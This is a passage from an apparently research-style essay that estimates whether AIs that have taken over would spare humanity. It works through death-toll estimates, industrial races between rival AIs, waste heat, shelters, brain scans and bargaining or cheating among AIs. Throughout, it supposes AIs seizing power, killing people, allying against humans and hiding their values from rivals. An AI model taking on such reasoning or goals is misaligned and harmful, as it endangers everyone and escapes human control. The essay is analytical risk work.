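
### Few deaths or nearly everyone

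John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt's notes in 2026, doubts that a takeover would kill an intermediate share of humanity. He argues that if AIs began to boil the oceans, people would fight back and either stop the AIs early or give them a reason to exterminate everyone. Hospitals, power grids and armies also tend to limit deaths until they collapse, after which deaths rise sharply. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, in which about half of fatal crashes kill everyone on board and only a few kill around half of them.

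The comparison is suggestive, but unlike a crash, a powerful AI might be able to control how many people it kills. Levin's other argument applies more directly to these estimates. When present-day AIs defy people, they have often slipped into a confused or malicious state. A future AI in such a state might kill everyone without calculating what resources it would give up by sparing them.

Levin gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die if AI takes over. This figure seems to be based only on the 37 percent of outcomes in which more than 1 percent die. If half of humanity died on average in the middle group, the average across those outcomes would be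 (29 + 4) / 37, or 89 percent. If there were also a 10 percent chance of a takeover that killed almost nobody, the average would fall to about 70 percent.

Some of these deaths would come before any AI was secure enough to be generous. Greenblatt points out that human coups often kill surprisingly few people, and that an AI gaining power gradually could provoke resistance by killing. Critics replied that coup leaders need people to rule over, whereas AIs would not. The danger also grows with the number of rogue AIs, because only one of them has to benefit from mass killing. An AI that would choose a slower, less deadly plan if it were alone might start a nuclear war or a pandemic if it expected a rival to strike first.

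## Whether a small cost becomes decisive when AIs compete

Most estimates of what AIs would give up to spare humans count what all the AIs would lose together. An AI with rivals would also lose something relative to them. If all AIs waited a month before expanding, they would lose about one part in 60 billion of the resources within their reach. But if only one waited, and AIs doubled in size every month, a rival that started the month at the same size would end it twice as large.

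The calculations here are illustrative. Most involve two AIs that start with equal resources and divide whatever nobody owns yet in proportion to their size. One AI, the sparer, keeps humans alive, while its rival does nothing for them.

### Upkeep

People need food, air and a tolerable temperature for as long as they live, so their upkeep is a recurring cost. Suppose this upkeep lowers the growth rate of an AI that spares humans by a billionth, while its rival grows 10^50-fold, more than today's industry could grow before it ran out of matter. In the earlier formula for recurring costs, gt is then about 115, and the AI that spares humans ends up about one part in nine million smaller than its rival.

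Even this figure is too high, because people need a roughly fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share of the output of the AI that spares them as that output grows. If supporting people starts out taking a billionth of that AI's growth and the amount never rises, the AI never falls more than a billionth behind its rival, however long they compete.

Upkeep is a heavier burden while industry is small. Suppose Earth's fields had failed and people lived on food grown under lamps, with 1 percent of the electricity ending up as calories. Feeding 8 billion people would take about 80 terawatts, four times the world's current energy use. After industry had doubled ten times, that would be about 0.4 percent of its energy use. If feeding people reduced the sparer's growth by 0.4 percent at that point, the sparer would end up about 0.4 percent smaller than its rival, as if it had started two days late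 in an economy that doubles every year.

### A month's delay

A delay can do much more damage. If industry doubles in a time D and the sparer stops growing for a time d, its size relative to its rival falls to

2^(−d/D)

Both then grow at the same rate, so the gap stays. Without a delay, each would get 50 percent of the unclaimed resources.

| Time for industry to double | Sparer's share after a week's delay | After a month's delay | After a year's delay |
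|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 49.8 percent | 49 percent | 41 percent |
| 1 year | 49.7 percent | 49 percent | 33 percent |
| 1 month | 46 percent | 33 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 10 days | 38 percent | 11 percent | almost nothing |
| 1 week | 33 percent | 5 percent | almost nothing |

The loss is greater when an AI has more rivals. If it falls to half the size of its only rival, it loses a third of what it would have had. If it falls to half the size of each of a hundred rivals, it loses almost half.

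The most detailed estimates of D come from the physicist Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. Binder assumes that robots and computers do all the work, that the economy reinvests everything it makes, and that technology otherwise stays as it is. Allowing for mine depletion and construction delays, he estimates that such an economy would double in 9 months to 1.2 years, which he says is in line with other estimates, including one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025). If some output went to consumption, doubling might take 1.2 to 2.2 years.

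Better technology could shorten these times. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar power system out of thin panels meant to last one year instead of 25. The system, including the factories that build it, could double in ten days to a month. This is a limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and Binder thinks robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, might hold back the rest of the economy.

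These are estimates of what is possible. The person who reposted Fin Moorhouse's 2026 podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses provide very little information about how likely such growth is. Binder expects the transition from today's economy to take several years because there are currently few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. The rows for one and two years are therefore better supported than those for a week or ten days.

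### How much an AI would have to care

At a doubling time of one year, a month's delay hardly affects who wins. The AI that spares humans still gets 49 percent of the resources and can use them as it likes. But that is nearly 3 percent less than it would otherwise have had, and an AI that cared only slightly about people would give up far less.

An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to spare humans would accept falling behind by about a tenth of a second. One willing to give up a thousandth, roughly the threshold for strong motivation in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, would accept about a day. Greenblatt's exception for industrial races therefore seems too narrow. It requires a loss of "a substantial fraction of resources", but an AI willing to give up only a billionth can be deterred from sparing humans by a loss much too small to affect its place in the race.

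The size of the loss also depends on when the AIs divide the unclaimed resources. Suppose the sparer grows just as its rival does, but a month later, and growth has slowed to one doubling every ten years by the time they divide the resources. The sparer then gets 49.9 percent. If both AIs had agreed beforehand who would own what, the delay would not affect their shares.

Other ways of dividing resources are harsher. If the first to arrive takes everything, a sparer that leaves the same solar system a month after its rival could lose nearly everything, unless it finds a way to go faster. If the two AIs fight, the larger one may take what the smaller one already owns. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder notes that if economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, and that military power still depends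 on industry.

### How soon industry and people come into conflict

An AI that spares humans doesn't have to slow its growth until its industry threatens people. Nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat, so even an industry that emitted no carbon dioxide would eventually make Earth too hot if it kept growing. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square meter of Earth's surface. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square meter on average. We can use their formula for how waste heat warms a planet to calculate how many doublings of energy use would bring Earth to each of their danger levels.

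| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today's energy use | Eventual warming | What Balbi and Lingam expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6 | 0.7°C | No danger level |
| 9 percent | 9 | 6°C | Possible collapse of biodiversity |
| 18 percent | 10 | 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and many other mammals |
| 72 percent | 12 | 42°C | Loss of much of the planet's water |

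At one doubling a year, people would have about a decade before much of Earth became too hot for them. At one doubling a month, they would have less than a year, although the oceans take years to warm fully and could delay the worst heat for a few more doublings. People would have little warning, because only four doublings separate barely noticeable warming from lethal heat.

Solar panels on Earth would help a little, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the planet anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, they heat Earth at best 30 percent as much as other sources that deliver the same power, which allows less than two more doublings of power use for the same heating. Panels also need land, and if industry covered the fields with them, people would starve before Earth became too hot for them.

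The conflict would be short, though. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now, or between 11 and 12 doublings. Solar power elsewhere in the solar system could supply a billion times more than that, or another 30 doublings. To keep growing, an AI would have to move most of its industry into space anyway, after which Earth would be only a tiny part of what it could use. An AI that spared humans would therefore mainly lose time, by moving earlier than it otherwise would.

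Fossil fuels are an exception, because avoiding them slows growth for as long as they would have been useful. Binder estimates that an automated economy could grow at 58 percent a year on fossil fuels, even if extracting oil and gas took five times as much equipment as it does now, compared with 50 percent on nuclear power and 45 percent on solar power with batteries. After five years of continuous growth at these rates, a sparer using nuclear power would have 40 percent of the two AIs' combined industry, and one using solar power would have 34 percent. Burning coal on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate long before waste heat mattered. An AI that wanted to protect the climate might therefore lose more by giving up coal in the first few years than by anything it did for people later.

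### What the sparer could put off

The Eudaimonians in the earlier thought experiment could race as hard as the Locusts because the happy people they wanted did not exist yet. An AI that wants the people living today to stay alive can't wait until the race is over to protect them. If it lets them die, it can create other people later, but it can't bring back the ones it cared about.

How well deferral works therefore depends on what the AI wants. An AI that cared about humanity only as a species could store human DNA and a library, let everyone die, and raise new humans a million years later. An AI that wanted a universe with happy minds wouldn't need the DNA. Only an AI that cared about particular people, or objected to killing, would have to protect people during the race, when doing so would set it back most.

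Such an AI could still look for ways to protect people that delayed it less than keeping Earth as it is. Greenblatt proposes building shelters partway through the expansion. This partial deferral works because shelters would take up a smaller share of a larger industry. After ten doublings, when Earth might be approaching 12°C of warming, growing everyone's food under lamps would take the 0.4 percent of energy mentioned earlier. But the AI would have to start well before then, because finding and moving 8 billion people takes time, and some would hide or fight.

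Saving only a small fraction of people would be much easier. A million people would need one eight-thousandth as much food as 8 billion, or about 0.00005 percent of the energy of an industry that had doubled ten times. An AI that cared moderately about people but was under pressure from a race might save a million of them and let the rest die.

Evacuating people into space would take more energy, but not an impossible amount. Lifting 8 billion people out of Earth's gravity would take about as much energy as the world now uses in 17 days, if they weighed 60 kilograms each and the launchers wasted nothing. If the ships and supplies weighed a hundred times as much as the passengers, it would take as much as the world now uses in four to five years. After ten doublings, industry would use that much in less than two days. Real launchers would waste a lot of energy, and the habitats would have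 to be ready before anyone left.

Stored brain scans come closest to true deferral, because an AI could record people during the race and run the recordings afterward. But scanning takes time. In the discussion of the notes, Greenblatt said that the main sacrifice in either sheltering or scanning people was the delay from rounding them up, and that the two delays seemed comparable. Critics added that being scanned is the same as death if nobody ever runs the scan. Greenblatt agreed, but thought that running scans would use so few resources that an AI would do it if it had any motive to. Many people would also regard being scanned as being killed.

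None of these methods avoids the delay completely. Shelters, evacuation and scans might reduce it from years to weeks. If industry doubled every year, an AI willing to give up a few percent of its resources could accept a delay of weeks. But if industry doubled every week, a delay of one week would leave the AI that spared humans with only a third of the resources.

### Holding back alone

If an AI leaves Earth alone to spare humans, a rival may take the planet instead. The first AI would then have lost part of its share of resources without saving anyone. Greenblatt notes that if some AIs want to expand quickly, they will do so unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

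Heat makes this worse, because it spreads over the whole planet no matter whose factories produce it. Suppose two AIs each have half of Earth's industry and one of them shuts its half down. The other has to double its industry once to produce as much heat as both did before. The AI that shut down has dropped out of the competition, and people have gained one doubling time, which might be a year or a week.

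The sparer can do more good alone by building shelters, because a shelter can protect people from its rival's heat as well as its own. But it must also be able to defend the shelters, because a rival that could threaten the people inside could demand resources for leaving them alone, like the minority in Christiano's hypothetical that threatens to destroy the world. The sparer might do better to hide its shelters, or to hide how much it cares about the people in them.

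AIs that care about people might also free-ride on one another. Ten of them might each be willing to pay for a tenth of the shelters but not for all the shelters, so they would need an agreement even if they had no enemies.

### What an agreement could achieve

Rivals can usually find a division that both would prefer to a destructive fight, as in Assadi's example of two countries on the brink of war. Political scientists call this idea the bargaining model of war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to conflict between humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power. Goldstein leaves out much stronger AIs because humans don't bargain with the ants they step on. AIs of equal strength could still bargain with one another, and human survival might then depend on a deal in which people had no say.

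If all the AIs agreed to wait a month, none would lose share to the others, and each would lose only about one part in 60 billion of its resources. AIs that cared about people could also compensate the others for waiting. If they were willing to give up a billionth of their resources for this, and the other AIs cared nothing for people, they could cover everyone's loss as long as they held at least a sixtieth of all resources. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth's environment as well might delay the AIs by up to three years. To cover the loss from a three-year delay, the AIs that cared about people would need to hold about 60 percent of all resources.

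The AIs that don't care might demand more than they would lose from the delay, but there is a lot of room to bargain. If the AIs that care held half of all resources, they would be willing to give up as much as 30 times what everyone would lose from the month's delay.

AIs might also go further than a treaty and merge into a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals, as Wei Dai suggests in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Dai counted this against Hanson's hope that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property, since merged AIs would not need such laws. But if the merged agent weighted each member's goals by its resources, a small minority that cared about people could be enough to save them, as in the deal with payments.

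Cooperation among AIs would not help people if none of the AIs wanted people alive. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with different goals would ally against humanity, even if they could not read each other's code. If AIs could make deals to stop racing each other, they could also use that ability to help them take power in the first place.

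### How the bargain could fail

Goldstein lists three things that can prevent a bargain, and each could also affect rival AIs. The first is disagreement about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 10 percent of everything, and each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning the rest. Each expects to get 54 percent of the original total by fighting. No division can give both sides that much, so they fight, although at least one of them must be wrong about its chances.

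Changes in power make agreements between AIs harder to sustain when the economy is growing faster. An AI that is about to become twice as strong as its rival can promise not to use its advantage, but it may have no reason to keep the promise a month later, so the rival might prefer to attack now. Faster growth is also when an AI that spares humans most needs an agreement.

The third obstacle is a lack of focal points, meaning obvious lines that each side expects the other to respect. Countries at war sometimes spare cities or stop at rivers. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so such limits might not work between them and humans. AIs that want to limit a conflict with one another might use Earth as a line, since a rule against industry on its surface is easy to state and violations would be easy to see.

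AIs may also fail to reach an agreement because more than one would be acceptable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives the example of two people who would both rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, so they may fail to meet at either. Suppose one AI has most of its factories on Earth and another has most of its factories in orbit. The first wants all industry to pause while people reach safety, and the second wants only industry on Earth to pause. Both plans would save people, and both AIs might prefer either plan to war, but people on Earth could die while the AIs spend months arguing over which plan to adopt.

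AIs might overcome some of these problems better than states have. *Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 post, proposes that rivals hand their weapons to an AI they all trust to enforce a deal. They could train this AI together, inspect its inner workings and share custody of it. The post concedes that inspecting an AI does not fully reveal how it will behave, and that one side might secretly sabotage the training. But it argues that verification only has to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative. It also predicts that small agreements will grow into larger ones, since anyone who finds the division of power acceptable would rather make it permanent than risk losing it.

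Work on AI commitments often makes the stronger assumption that AI systems have complete information about each other's code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes proposals in which each system reads the other's source code and promises to cooperate only if the other does. Present-day AI systems consist largely of billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, so reading them would not be enough without much better methods for understanding them.

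One comment on *Freeing Thucydides* says that if AIs could make deals with one another, selection would be much weaker, and a future like the one in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* would be less likely. Another warns that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing may become unbearable before anyone can reach a deal, so that "the situation ends in fire". Both could be right about different periods. If so, humans would be in most danger early on, when AIs could already ruin Earth but had not yet learned to trust one another.

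### One holdout

Suppose ten equal AIs agree to pause for a month and one of them secretly keeps growing. If industry doubles every year, the cheater ends up with 10.5 percent of all industry instead of 10, and the others can easily punish it. If industry doubles every month, the cheater ends up with 18 percent, but the other nine together are still more than four times its size.

If industry doubles every week, the cheat is larger than all the others combined after about 22 days and has 69 percent of the total by the end of the month. The pact can then hold only if the others notice within the first week or two and can stop the cheat by force. An industry growing this fast would be hard to hide because it would need a lot of material and give off a lot of heat. But AIs with factories scattered over the solar system might have trouble telling an illegal expansion from a legal one in time.

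The AIs may be safer agreeing on how to divide resources than on how fast to grow. If the ten of them agreed in advance that each would get a tenth of the unclaimed resources, an AI that doubled its industry would gain nothing unless it was also willing to break the agreement by force. The AIs could then wait a month or a century and lose only the small amount of resources that moved out of everyone's reach in the meantime. They would still need enough weapons, or an enforcer they trusted enough, to make a later grab unprofitable.

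A locust is a more dangerous holdout than a cheat because it wants to expand for its own sake. If it doesn't mind where it starts, the others might offer it resources to start somewhere else, such as Mercury. If it refuses, they have to defeat or contain it before they can safely slow down. Nine AIs could probably do this to one locust of equal size, though a war near Earth might kill the people they were trying to protect. If the locust held half of all industry, the others might decide that sparing anyone was too risky until the war was over.

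### Selection or a single decision

Natural selection works through repetition, but a race over Earth might happen only once and last a few doublings. In the example with monthly doublings, the AI that spares Earth ends up with a third of the unclaimed resources and still cares about people, and there is no reason for its share to shrink further. Because there is only one Earth, selection would remove such AIs only if they repeatedly had to make similar sacrifices elsewhere.

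The danger to people comes instead from AIs that foresee the loss and decide not to accept it. Bostrom's far-sighted powers make much the same choice, but they could reopen their theaters later. Owners who stopped supporting a hospital might also resume their support later, but the patients would be dead by then. Suppressing a value for a month can therefore do as much harm as losing it forever if the value depends on keeping particular people alive.

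Whether the AIs make that decision depends on how much they care and what they expect of each other. Suppose that two AIs both want people to survive, that neither can save them alone, and that industry doubles every month. If they agree to wait a month and both do, each gets half of the unclaimed resources. If one breaks the agreement, it gets two-thirds. An AI that would give up more than 17 percent of those resources to keep people alive will wait as long as it believes the other will, so it needs only reassurance. An AI that cares less will race even if it trusts the other completely. Both would be better off if they waited, but someone would have to enforce the agreement.

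At one doubling a year, the dividing line falls to about 1.4 percent. AIs that care only slightly are below it in either case, so their good intentions are of little use without enforcement.

Selection could still matter before this decision. If developers and markets favor AIs that put growth first for a long time, fewer of the AIs that eventually hold power might care about people at all. But once several powerful AIs exist, however they came about, a single round of competition could be enough to kill everyone.

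| | A small aggregate cost can be decisive | It probably isn't decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Several AIs have similar strength | One AI is far ahead of any rival |
| Speed of growth | Industry doubles about as fast as people can reach safety, or faster | Growth has slowed by the time AIs divide what is left |
| Ownership | Resources go to the largest or the first to arrive | AIs have fixed their shares in advance and can defend them |
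| Strength of care | The AI would give up a billionth of its resources | The AI would give up more than the delay takes from it |
| What the AI cares about | The people now living | Future people, whom it can create after the race |
| Agreement | There is none, or a cheat can win before others notice | All AIs wait together and can stop a cheat quickly |
| Rivals' goals | A strong locust refuses every offer | Rivals accept payment, or others can contain them |
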